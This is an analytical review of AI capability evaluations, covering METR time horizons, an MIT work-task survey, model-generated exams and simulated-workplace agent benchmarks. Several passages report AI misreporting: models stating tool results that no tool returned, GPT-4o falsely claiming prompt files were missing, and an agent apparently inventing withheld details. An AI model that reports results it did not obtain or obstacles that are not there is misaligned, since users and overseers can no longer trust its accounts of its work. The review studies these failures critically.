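METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a much steeper curve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested models on 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest is picking out a certain type of file from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the longest is speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used software to score the results.

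When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own MIT data. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks of a certain length, METR's slope implies that it would succeed at 34% of tasks ten times as long, and the MIT slope implies 53%.

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern a "crashing wave" and the flat one a "rising tide". When the curve is steep, a model that can do one-hour tasks still fails at most one-day tasks, but better models then rapidly master those too. When it is flat, models improve at tasks of all lengths together, and workers see the change coming.

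Success rates rise faster in METR's results than in the MIT survey, but more slowly than the word "wave" suggests. Kwa and colleagues define a model's "time horizon" as the length of task it completes with a given probability. They found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, and that a model's 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon. On a logistic curve, the success rate for a given task therefore rises from 20% to 80% while the horizon grows 25-fold. That takes 4.6 doublings, or a little over two and a half years. At the pace the MIT survey found, the same rise would take nearly seven years.

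The fivefold gap between the two horizons also implies a slope of about −2 for a typical single model in METR's tests. The combined slope of −1.08 is probably shallower because pooling models of very different ability flattens the curve. But in the MIT data, the curves for single models are mostly no steeper than the combined one, so comparing single models would make the difference between the two studies even larger.

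Mertens and colleagues consider several explanations:

- **Very short tasks.** METR's data include tasks of a few seconds, at which models almost always succeed. But without the shortest tasks, METR's slope is still −0.99.
- **Combining models and occupations.** This could flatten the MIT curve, but the separate curves are flat too.
- **Errors in the durations.** The researchers think that the errors would have to be implausibly large.
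- **The kind of task.** METR's tasks mostly have a definite solution, such as finding a bug, while many work tasks have many acceptable answers. The researchers consider this potentially more important than the other explanations.

The format of the test is a more likely cause of the steep curve than software work itself. If software work were the cause, computer and mathematical occupations in the MIT survey should have a steep curve too, but their slope is only −0.29. In METR's tests, a model has to produce something that works, and a single mistake can make it fail. In the survey, a model writes up to 700 words about a software task, and a worker reads them without running anything.

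Other evidence suggests that the time a task takes people is sometimes a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. In a note on its method's limits, METR (2026) mentions a test based on freelance software jobs in which the price of a job, a rough measure of the time it takes, did not correlate with a model's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, although difficulty rose steadily outside that range. This plateau doesn't explain the flat MIT curve, because 80% of the MIT ratings are for tasks that take between 30 minutes and 25 hours, where METR's curve is steep.

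### What the reported durations measure

The accuracy of the MIT curve depends on the accuracy of the task durations used to plot it. METR timed people on most of its tasks, whereas in the MIT survey one worker estimated how long each task would take. It's also unclear what the workers were estimating. One scenario calls for a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, which the worker estimated would take four hours. That presumably includes making the slides, but a model only has to write their content in 700 words or fewer. The estimate of a week for designing a leadership programme raises the same problem.

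If the durations describe the full job and the answers are only outlines, the curve should be flat, because an outline of a week's work isn't much harder to write than an outline of an afternoon's. The flat curve would then show that models can outline long tasks about as well as short ones, without showing that they can do them.

Mertens and colleagues argue that if the word limit lowers the scores of long tasks most, the true curve is even flatter than the one they found. That is correct if workers hold a 700-word answer to the standard of the full job. If they judge it relative to its length, the limit makes long tasks easier. The researchers could find out which standard workers use by giving some models a much higher limit and comparing the ratings.

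Long tasks may also be harder to grade. A mistake in the restaurant bill, a five-minute task, is easy to find. The flaws in a nine-month leadership programme might not appear until months after it starts, so a worker who reads the plan once can easily miss them. *Rising Tides*, a blog post about the March version, similarly suggests that workers may grade long tasks more generously or get tired. Its author, a self-described layperson who wrote it with the help of AI models, also suspects that many participants guessed they were grading AI, because Prolific advertises to AI developers. These concerns are reasonable, but the post offers no data to support them.

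A short answer may also have made a task look quick, because workers estimated the duration after reading the answers. This seems to have made little difference, since the slope in the paper's appendix is −0.26 when based only on estimates that workers gave beforehand. However, the appendix contradicts the main text about how many such estimates there were. The appendix lists them for all 60,845 ratings, but according to the main text only 0.6% of the sample gave the estimate first.

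### How large the errors would have to be

Random errors in the durations flatten the curve because they mix short tasks with long ones. In a simulation, Mertens and colleagues started from METR's slope of −1.08 and added random errors to the reported durations until the slope flattened to −0.27. By then, half of the durations were off by more than a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible.

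But the simulation adds errors to the reported durations as if they were correct, when they already contain whatever errors the workers made. Calculating how much of the existing variation would have to be error is more informative. Under the usual simplifying assumptions that errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale and unrelated to the true duration, about three-quarters of the variance would have to be error, which corresponds to a median error of a factor of about 2.4.

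One person's guess about an invented task could easily be wrong by that much, and real working times sometimes vary even more. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors software tasks from METR's own projects, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

Even so, errors in the durations are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because they would have to account for most of the variation in the data. Leaving out the shortest and longest tenth, the reported durations range from half an hour to 25 hours, a factor of 50. The true durations would have to range over a factor of only about seven, which is hard to believe for tasks that include both restaurant bills and leadership programmes. If the median error were a factor of two, the true slope would be about −0.5, still less than half as steep as METR's.

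Errors in the ratings, which the simulation leaves out, also flatten the curve. If workers wrongly accepted a fifth of the bad answers and wrongly rejected a fifth of the good ones, the drop in success from short to long tasks would look 40% smaller than it is. Mertens and colleagues expect noise in the ratings to have little effect on their estimates, but they can't measure that noise with only one judge per scenario. Together, the two kinds of error could account for much of the gap between the studies. The true MIT curve is probably still flatter than METR's, but by less than the published slopes suggest.

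### The forecast for 2030

To estimate how fast models were improving, Mertens and colleagues added each model's release date to the equation and used only the leading models of each quarter. The log-odds of success rose by 0.41 per year, enough to raise a 60% success rate to about 69% in a year. If the trend continues, models will succeed at most text-based tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030, depending on task length.

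The paper also reports that the length of task that models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is much shorter than METR's seven months, mostly because the curve is flat. When success hardly depends on length, a small improvement lets models reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. With the same yearly gain and a slope of −1.08, the doubling time would be more than nine months. Mertens and colleagues point out this problem and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

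The forecast extends a trend from six quarters of model releases by more than four years. The researchers describe it as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. They got similar results with a different type of curve.

Neither curve accounts for graders rejecting good answers. If workers reject one in ten perfect answers, because of personal taste or a misreading, no model can score above 90%. METR warns of a similar problem in its own tests, where a few faulty tasks could keep every model below 99%. The MIT survey could estimate this limit by mixing answers from skilled workers with those from models. The workers' answers would also show whether an answer rated 9 is really better than an average worker's, since participants currently have no human answer for comparison.

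Even an accurate forecast would not show how much work companies will hand over to AI. Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, reports Mertens's warning that the success rates don't show what share of tasks can or should be automated today. A scenario supplies information that, in a real company, may be incomplete, hard to bring together or legally restricted.

For a task of median length, the equation predicts that leading models released at the start of 2027 will succeed about 80% of the time. The success rate of models released since August 2025 should already have risen much of the way from 70% to 80%. The researchers could test this part of the forecast now by having workers grade those models' answers to scenarios already in the pool.

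## Generated exams with materials and answer keys

The MIT survey needs a worker to grade every answer. A language model can remove that need if it also writes an answer key and a scoring program. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) tested this idea in *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution working paper. They had three models write practical exams for O*NET tasks. The exams come with invented data files, which would not fit in a 150-word scenario. No person has to read the exams beforehand or grade the answers.

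### Choosing the tasks

The study started with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. For each task, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether a person could do it remotely and whether a 90-minute practical exam was feasible, and listed the materials and tools the exam would require. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler kept only tasks that needed no tools and no materials other than text and data. That left 149 tasks, or 7.2%.

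The MIT screen kept over 90% of management and computing tasks, compared with 7% and 4% here. The main reason is that the MIT screen required only a small time saving, while Claude judged whether an exam could test the task without any tools. Claude's labels also look too strict. Claude considered images necessary for at least 75% of the tasks in each group, although many of these occupations work mostly with text and numbers.

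The researchers did not count spreadsheets or text editors as tools, so the 149 selected tasks include "Calculate revenue, sales, and expenses, using financial accounting or spreadsheet software." An online merchant would use software for these calculations, but the tested model has to do them in text. The average score on this task was 12.9%, the second lowest in the study.

### How a model writes an exam

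The generator model works through six prompts, each of which includes what it wrote in the earlier steps.

| Step | What the generator model writes | Does the tested model see it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Overview | The exam's purpose and structure, including any trick questions | No |
| 2. Instructions | The assignment and the questions | Yes |
| 3. Materials | Invented data, with notes on how they lead to the answers | Only the data |
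| 4. Submission format | The exact structure of the answer file | Yes |
| 5. Answer key | The correct answers, how to derive them, and a pass mark | No |
| 6. Scoring script | A Python program that compares a submission with the key | No |

Because a script scores the exams, the generator is instructed to leave candidates no arbitrary choices, such as their own account codes, and to avoid questions that call for a justification. These rules make the scores reproducible, but they limit the exam to the parts of the work that have a fixed answer. A financial adviser who devises a plan for paying off debts, for example, also has to choose between several reasonable plans and explain the choice to the client.

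The prompt also sets the difficulty. A qualified beginner in the occupation should score more than 80% on a basic exam, which is the kind the paper reports scores for. No beginner has taken one, so it's unknown whether the exams meet this target.

### Automatic checks and how many exams passed

The generator model then checks its own exam. It has to confirm that:

- the data for the candidate are separate from the notes for the evaluator
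- the exam doesn't claim to include an image that it only describes
- the exam doesn't cite an invented website or news story
- the exam makes sense as a whole, meaning that it is practical, realistic, unambiguous and fairly scored.

Finally, the pipeline runs the answer key through the scoring script. If the key scores below 99%, the generator writes a new key and a new script. After three failed attempts, the exam counts as invalid.

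The three generators were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The last two rows of the table give the lowest and highest rates across the three occupation groups.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid exams, out of 149 | 123 (83%) | 116 (78%) | 24 (16%) |
| Business and finance | 61 of 68 | 46 of 68 | 12 of 68 |
| Computing and mathematics | 15 of 21 | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
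| Management | 47 of 60 | 52 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Answer key scored below 99% | 9–29% | 8–10% | 15–28% |
| Exam did not make sense | 0–1% | 0–10% | 50–77% |

The faults the paper lists don't explain all of Gemini's invalid exams. In business and finance, 32% of its exams were invalid, but the listed faults add up to 14% at most.

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler developed the pipeline with Claude, and they think this helped Claude. But o3's yield may also be low because o3 checks exams more strictly. Each model judged its own exams, and o3 rejected 69% of its business exams as senseless, whereas Claude rejected 1.5% of its own. The researchers inspected several of the exams that o3 rejected and agreed with the rejections, but Claude's exams may have had the same faults without Claude rejecting them.

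Some of the faults that o3 found would hardly have affected the study. It rejected an exam for labour relations specialists because a candidate could omit a required summary, lose only four points and still pass. That exam would have been usable, since the study uses scores and ignores pass marks. A more serious fault was a script that scored a contract clause by how closely its wording matched the key. According to o3, a candidate could cut bereavement leave to an illegal two days and still get full marks. Another exam gave two contradictory versions of the answer format, so a candidate who followed the wrong one would fail even with correct answers.

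In one flawed exam for computer programmers, candidates had to correct errors in a program and recheck it. For each part, they were to enter "pass" in the answer file's "status" field if all the visible tests passed on their own computer, and "fail" otherwise. They would in effect have graded themselves, and a model without tools could not have run the tests. The check caught this exam, but del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler say they cannot rule out similar errors in exams that passed.

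Having several models check each exam would make such errors less likely. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best single model found 13 of 24 faults that experts had corrected in a set of biological data analysis tasks, while five models together found 20. A shared checker would also make the yields comparable. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checks to questions from six generators, and the share of invalid questions ranged only from 3.5% to 14.1% across generators. But those were single questions, which are easier to write than an exam with data and a script.

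### Why a perfect score does not make the key correct

The scoring script takes two files, a candidate's answers and the answer key. To check the key, the pipeline submits it as the candidate's answers, so the script compares the key with itself. If the script only tests whether each answer matches the key, even a key with wrong answers will score 100%.

The check catches some mistakes, such as a field with different names in the key and the script, or a script that does its own calculation and gets a different result. But it only tests whether the key and the script are consistent, not whether the answers follow from the materials.

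If a model had written the key for the restaurant bill and made the calamari mistake, the key would still score 100%. Tested models would lose marks for correct totals and gain them for making the same mistake.

Real answer keys contain such errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) reports an audit of a test of medical calculations with keys derived partly by GPT-4. It describes three errors that comparing the keys with themselves would not have revealed. GPT-4 seems to have mistaken a haemoglobin value for albumin in one question, the code for a coma scale counted one value twice in another, and a third question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

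Wrong keys also favour the model that wrote them, because it tends to repeat its mistakes when it takes the test. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with those on human-written tests. A model's score on its own test was inflated by about 10% of the average score in mathematics and 6% in language understanding. To isolate the effect of the keys, the researchers had each model write answer keys for human-written questions. They attribute 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong keys, and the rest to the models' choice of topics and wording.

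*CodeAssay* (2026), a programming benchmark, uses a stricter check that requires the reference solution to pass its tests and the tests to reject incorrect solutions. A pipeline for work exams could do the same by changing some of the key's answers and confirming that the score falls. This would have exposed the script that accepted the illegal clause. But to find wrong answers in the key, someone has to solve the exam without seeing the key, preferably a person who does the job.

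Faulty answer keys may distort scores more than rankings. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of a medical test in which one model flagged doubtful keys and a second reviewer tried to defend them. Removing the 125 questions whose keys neither accepted raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking of the 12 models. The effect could be larger in the Brookings exams, because the models that wrote the keys also took the exams.

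### Scores and failed submissions

Thirteen models took the exams. Excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo, those released in 2024 scored 40.5% on average and those released in 2025 scored 66.5%. These figures are mainly of historical interest because all of the models are now out of date. The scores also don't separate wrong answers from submissions that the script could not read, which counted as zero.

| Model | Submissions that failed | Median score |
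|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 89% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43% | 34.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9% | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 76.0 |
| o3 | 5% | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2% | 77.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7% | 79.4 |

On average, 34% of submissions from the 2024 models failed, compared with 5% from the 2025 models. Leaving out the failures raises the average score from 40.5% to about 62% (40.5 ÷ 0.66) for the 2024 models and from 66.5% to about 70% (66.5 ÷ 0.95) for the 2025 models, which shrinks the improvement from 26 points to about eight. The true difference may be somewhat larger, because the older models may have failed mostly on the harder exams.

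So most of the reported progress consists of models producing output the script could score. Some of that is real progress at doing the work. GPT-4o often explained how to do the exam instead of doing it, or claimed that files in the prompt were missing, and an employer would count both as failures. But a model that did all the calculations correctly and misnamed the fields in its answer file would also get zero, and the paper doesn't say how often this happened. GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored roughly 30% in earlier versions of the study, which suggests that its result depended heavily on how the exam was set up.

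A second program that recovers answers from badly formatted files would help separate the two kinds of failure. One kind can be much more common than the other. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a review of 100 questions from a well-known set of school mathematics problems. About 30 were invalid, 93% of them because of faulty automatic grading and only 3% because of wrong answer keys.

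The scores for individual tasks are harder to interpret. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler conclude that models are good at conceptual work and bad at handling data. Their example of conceptual work is helping to develop an annual budget, which they describe as strategic thinking and discussion of resources. The average score on this task was 98.1%, but the exams avoid open questions, so the score can't reflect much discussion.

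Similar tasks also appear at both ends of the list. Models averaged 100% on scheduling classes but 23.7% on a casino manager's work schedules and attendance records. They averaged 81.0% on an online merchant's order totals, taxes and shipping costs, but 12.9% on the merchant's revenue and expenses. Each task had at most three exams, so one unusually easy or faulty exam could put a task at either end of the list.

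### Whether models do better on their own exams

To test whether a model does well on an exam it has written, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler used the 13 tasks for which all three generators had produced a valid exam. Each row of the table is a generator and each column is a tested model. This report adds the averages.

| Exams written by | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score | Average |
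|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | **53.77** | 55.58 | 43.42 | 50.9 |
| o3 | 26.22 | **43.38** | 20.84 | 30.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.46 | 67.47 | **63.23** | 67.7 |
| Average | 50.8 | 55.5 | 42.5 | 49.6 |

The paper's text gives o3's score on Gemini's exams as 72.46, but that is Claude's score. The correct figure for o3 is 67.47, which is still its best result.

Measuring self-preference requires adjusting the raw scores, because the exams differ in difficulty and the models in ability. The adjustment compares a model's score on its own exams with the score expected if it had no special advantage there. For o3, the expected score is the average on o3's exams plus o3's average as a tested model, minus the overall average, which gives 30.1 + 55.5 − 49.6 = 36.0. o3 actually scored 43.4 on its own exams, an advantage of 7.4 points. The same calculation gives an advantage of 2.6 points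 for Gemini and 1.6 for Claude.

These estimates are slightly too low, because a model's score on its own exams also raises the averages used in the calculation. By a simpler measure, the three scores in bold average 5.8 points higher than the other six (53.5 versus 47.7).

Thirteen tasks are too few to tell whether this advantage is real. The standard errors in the paper imply that scores on single exams have a standard deviation of about 36 points, so each average in the table has a standard error of about 10. Comparing models on the same exams removes some of this uncertainty, but not enough. o3 would have lost its advantage if it had scored zero instead of full marks on three of its own 13 exams, and one formatting mistake is enough to score zero. The tasks are also unrepresentative, because they had to pass o3's strict check.

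Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler conclude that self-preference exists but is not the main driver of performance. It is plausible that self-preference exists, but these data don't prove it. The claim that it is not the main driver is well supported, since even 7.4 points is small next to the differences between generators.

Other studies show that the effect varies widely. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Really Didn't Get That?*, had eight models write and answer questions about irony and wordplay in Chinese online comments, and people checked every question. Applying the same calculation to their results gives GPT 5.5 an advantage of about 20 points on its own questions and Kimi K2.6 a disadvantage of about 22. Zheng and colleagues found mostly small effects. GPT models did 2.6 points better on computer science questions written by their own family, while Claude did 9.1 points worse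 on questions from its own family. They note that a negative figure may only mean that a family writes harder questions.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found that self-preference in translation tests was larger when the model that wrote the test also graded it than when an independent program did. Self-preference was close to zero for chat prompts in English. The Brookings exams are in English and a script scores them, so a model can't gain by favoring its own style of answer, but it can still gain from errors in an answer key it wrote.

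### How much difficulty depends on the generator

Scores depended more on which model wrote the exam than on which model took it. The three tested models averaged 30% on o3's exams and 68% on Gemini's, although the exams covered the same 13 tasks and all three generators had the same description of a basic exam. A study that used only o3's exams would therefore have rated the models as much less capable than one that used only Gemini's. In the full study, o3's exams have little influence on the averages because o3 wrote only 24 of the 263 valid exams.

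Having people check the questions doesn't remove this problem. In the study by Hong and colleagues, the eight models averaged 49% on questions written by Llama 4 Maverick and 93% on those written by Qwen 3.5.

Harder exams aren't necessarily better. In the 13-task comparison, Claude earned only 54% of the marks on exams for which it had written the answer key, and o3 only 43%. These exams may be valid but hard, because a generator can choose the answers first and build the data around them, while the tested model has to find them. But ambiguous questions, wrong keys and formatting failures would also lower scores. Zheng and colleagues found that generators that wrote more invalid questions also tended to write questions that were worse at separating strong models from weak ones. They conclude that many question sets that look hard are hard because they are faulty.

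*Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) describes a method for controlling difficulty, in which the generator adjusts a test until a chosen model reaches a target score. This would make tests from different generators similarly difficult, but the researchers would then have chosen the average score themselves.

The models' ranking is more reliable than their scores. Gemini came last on all three sets of exams in the 13-task comparison, and only Claude and o3 changed places. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler also report that the ranking of all 13 models was much the same whichever model wrote the exams. The exams can therefore support the claim that one model is better than another at this kind of test, but not the claim that AI can do 66% of a job's text-based tasks.

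### The missing human checks

Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge most of these limits. They have no human scores to compare with the models', and no experts have examined a random sample of the exams. They warn that using language models to evaluate language models could create a closed system with no connection to real performance. They suggest asking experts to review a sample and paying freelancers to take the same exams.

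Neither check would have to be expensive. If experts examined 30 randomly chosen exams and found no serious faults, the share of exams with such faults would probably be below 10%. Freelancers new to an occupation could take the exams to show whether beginners really score above 80%. If they averaged 50%, that would suggest either that a model's score of 66% is much better than it now looks or that the exams are much worse.

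Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler also wrote that they were adding tools to the pipeline, but Brookings's page for *Self-building benchmarks* lists no later version. Other teams have since done parts of this work. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* includes generated scenarios that require tools. For *WorkBorne* (2026), reviewers gave the machine-written scoring rules for 50 generated tasks an average of 4.35 out of 5 for coverage, correctness and how easily a grader could verify them. Such ratings can expose a bad rule, but they don't show what score a competent worker would get.

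## Generated scenarios with tools and simulated workplaces

The Brookings exams supply all their data as text, but in many jobs people look something up in one program, change a record in another and write to a colleague. To test this kind of work, researchers give a model tools, which are program functions it can call, such as searching staff records or booking an appointment. A tool call consists of the function's name and its arguments, for example an employee's name and a date.

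Companies rarely give researchers access to their software, so a language model often simulates the software too, and sometimes the person making the request. The test result then depends on how well that model simulates a workplace, as well as on how well the scenario is written.

### Matching tasks to tools

*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, by Somerstep and colleagues at the University of Michigan and AT&T, has two parts. The first uses about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to estimate how much people use AI for each O*NET task. The second tests an agent on generated scenarios.

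The tools come from Smithery, an online directory of MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to models through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Of the 1,520 servers in the directory, an agent could connect to 627 without buying anything or obtaining special access. A language model then tested 8,233 tools, of which 2,763 returned real data that fitted their purpose.

To find tools for a task, the team converted task statements and server descriptions into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They kept task-server pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5, where 1 is the maximum. This criterion is loose because a server can resemble a task in topic without having the functions to complete it.

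Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, then receives an occupation, several of its task statements and the matching servers. It writes a request in a user's words, the intended sequence of steps, and the expected tool calls with their arguments and outputs. The request must combine all the tasks, require tools from more than one server, and include every name, date and number the agent needs.

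For a second version of the test, Kimi leaves out one to three details that the agent can't guess. It also lists the missing values and the questions a good agent would ask. In one example, a recruiter asks for interviews for "that senior opening" without giving the job title, the time or the hiring manager. An incomplete request like this is closer to real ones than a self-contained scenario is, but the missing value listed for the manager is an account number, 901234567. A real recruiter would answer with a name, and the agent would have to look up the number.

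The available tools cover few of the programs people use at work. O*NET lists 137 categories of workplace software, such as accounting software. Servers that passed validation matched 13 of them (9.5%), or 49 (35.8%) when the team also searched for product names such as QuickBooks. Including servers that had not passed raises these figures to 21 and 65 (47.4%). The paper's main text gives a maximum of 33%, which matches none of the four results. No tools can edit PDFs or slides. Of the 416 servers with at least one working tool, 285 can only read or process data, not change or store it.

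Somerstep and colleagues chose nine occupations that appear often in the ChatGPT conversations and have enough matching tools. The results therefore cover only jobs for which software is available, and only the parts of those jobs that the software supports.

### A quiz with one question

One scenario for a human resources specialist combines two task statements. The first is to provide management with information or training on matters such as interviewing and performance appraisals. The second is to schedule or administer tests for current or prospective employees. The tools come from two servers, one for exams and one for tracking leave.

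In the request, the specialist wants to test the Python skills of Sarah Chen, a software engineer. The agent has to find her in the staff records and check that she has a day of training leave left. It then has to write a question about data structures, make it into a one-question quiz, schedule the quiz between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. on a specified day, and return a link for her manager.

A company would be unlikely to make an engineer use a day of leave to answer one question. The request probably includes the leave check because the prompt requires tools from more than one server. Little of the first task remains, since the manager gets a link but no training on interviewing or appraisals. Both tasks belong to the same occupation, but the choice of tools connects them in this request.

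The expected workflow also ends with a faulty step, which is to retrieve the quiz results and schedule more training if the score is below 80%. The request doesn't mention this, and Sarah Chen can't have taken the quiz yet. An agent that does exactly what the specialist wants would skip this step, but the model judge expects it.

### What the scores measure

Somerstep and colleagues generated almost 5,000 scenarios covering 130 tasks, 100 servers and more than 1,000 tools. They then tested Kimi K2.5 on them, using simulated tools.

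| Measure | What the model judge checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The agent made the expected calls with equivalent arguments | About 60% correct |
| Workflow | The agent followed the right steps and passed results from one to the next | 4.08 out of 5 |
| Grounding | The tools' responses support the agent's claims | 3.7 out of 5 |

The paper concludes that AI gets the overall procedure right but often errs in the details. This is plausible, but the measures aren't equally strict. The judge is prompted to ignore content quality when scoring workflow, and to give a 4 to an agent that completes three of four steps. A workflow score of 4.08 can therefore occur even when a lot of work is unfinished.

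The tool-call measure is strict and may sometimes be wrong. Kimi writes the expected calls before any tool has run, so it has to invent values that only the tools could supply. When the agent looks up Sarah Chen, the simulated staff database returns the ID 4721. The model simulating the database isn't given the answer key, so the key will contain the same ID only by chance. The agent is right to use 4721 in its next call, but a judge comparing that call with the key may mark it wrong. Some of the 40% of calls that failed could have been correct calls marked wrong in this way.

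When details were withheld, the agent most often asked for some of them but not all. It still completed many workflows, which the paper takes as a sign that agents can infer enough of the rest. But the generation prompt requires the missing details to be impossible to guess from context, so it is more likely that the agent made up values and the simulated tools accepted them.

### One model in every role

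Kimi K2.5 wrote the scenarios and the answer keys, took the test, and simulated both the tools and the user. It is therefore likely to interpret its own requests as intended and to choose the steps it had planned. The exams with answer keys had a similar risk of favoring the model that wrote them, but a fixed script scored the answers and no model replied to the test-taker during the test.

The instructions for the simulated tools also make success easier. The simulator rejects calls with missing arguments, unknown arguments or the wrong type of data. Otherwise, it must return something useful and "fabricate plausible values when needed". So a search for Sarah Chen will usually find exactly one Sarah Chen, whereas a real database might contain two, or list her under another surname.

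The simulated user is also unusually helpful. Its prompt includes the expected workflow, and it has to redirect an agent that goes off course. If the agent doubts that a tool suits the task, the user reassures the agent, because the prompt describes mismatched tools as "expected". A real specialist would want to know that the agent was about to use a due diligence tool for a staff check.

The simulated user knew the expected steps, which weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Somerstep and colleagues found that agents followed the workflow better with a user than alone, and they infer that AI may be more likely to assist workers than to replace them. The improvement partly reflects the user's knowledge of those steps, and tool-call accuracy and grounding got worse in the same comparison.

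The user also can't see the tool calls and has to trust the agent's account of them, which can be false. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models had received no response from any tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a tool call and its final answer together, so the answer reported a result that the tool had never returned. The test software caused much of this by accepting the answer before running the tool. The grounding score in the economic index should catch such invented results, but the simulated user would accept them.

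Some of these biases raise the scores and others lower them, so the net effect is unknown. Running the same scenarios with different models as agent, tools and user would show how much the choice of model for each role affects the scores.

### How simulated tools and users differ from real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 31 models and 451 people play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did, complained less when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. The study concludes that an agent's success with a simulated user shows only that it can handle that simulator.

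More helpful users don't always raise an agent's score, though. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. An agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. So no single correction can convert scores with simulated users into scores with real ones.

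How closely a simulated tool matches the real one depends on what information the simulator has. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested simulations of 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app, against 50 recorded interactions. A simulator that had only the documentation returned generic error messages instead of the app's own error codes. Basing the simulation on the tools' observed behaviour roughly tripled the similarity of its responses to the real ones. The simulated tools in the economic index rely on documentation alone, so an agent gets little practice with the odd errors of real software.

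Such simulations can still be good enough for judging whether a task succeeded. In *Gecko* (2026), a model judge correctly identified 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. It correctly identified 87.5% of failures in both cases.

Scores also depend on which model is the judge. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that a Qwen judge scored agents from its own family 6.8% higher than a Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3% higher. The judges still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99.

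### Simulating a whole workplace

*OccuBench*, by Hu, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, uses no existing software. It covers 100 kinds of professional task, including emergency triage, customs processing and hotel pricing, across 10 industries. It doesn't use O*NET tasks, but it assigns each kind of task to a real job.

A language model, by default Gemini 3 Flash, plays the workplace. It receives rules for how the workplace operates, a list of tools, the starting situation, and notes on what each item means, such as that the number of available rooms falls after each booking. When the agent makes a tool call, the simulator writes the response. In the paper's notation,

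(sₜ₊₁, oₜ₊₁) = f(sₜ, aₜ; c),

where s is the state of the workplace, a is the agent's tool call, o is the response and c is the set of instructions. No database stores the state. The simulator has to work it out each time from its instructions and the conversation so far, so it can forget a booking or invent a room.

Models also write the tasks. For each kind of task, they prepare reference documents on 16 sub-topics, then generate the starting situation, tools, instructions, solution plan and grading criteria. To check that a task can be solved, an agent attempts it several times with and without the plan, and a model judge decides by majority vote whether each attempt meets the criteria. Another model repairs tasks that fail. Hu and colleagues removed tasks that were always or never solved. For each task, they also kept only the difficulty level at which agents succeeded least often without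 the plan. This left 382 test cases, averaging 16 tool calls each.

This procedure shows that a model can satisfy another model's criteria in a workplace simulated by a third, but not that a nurse or customs officer would consider the task realistic or the solution right. Some tasks on the *OccuBench* project page read like puzzles. For instance, the agent has to load a transformer of exactly 182 tonnes onto a ship, find a material with a friction coefficient of exactly 0.43, and keep a stability index between 0.82 and 0.95.

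In a more natural example, a delivery vehicle had 28% of its battery left and had to stay at or above 15%. Claude Opus 4.6 recharged first, made the trip and arrived with 82%. DeepSeek V3.2 left at once and arrived with 12.5%, so it failed. Recharging first was the more careful choice, but the simulator was inconsistent about how much charge the trip used, with 18 percentage points in one run and 15.5 in the other. If it had generated a figure of 12, DeepSeek would have passed.

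### Results and injected faults

The 15 models completed 65% of the cases on average, with scores ranging from 53.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79.6% for GPT-5.2. All of these models are now out of date. With 382 cases, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the models ranked second to fifth, at 69.6% to 72.3%, are practically tied.

Hu and colleagues emphasise that no model is best in every industry, but the evidence is weak because some industries have very few cases. The science scores are consistent with a total of 16 cases, so a single case would change a score by about six points.

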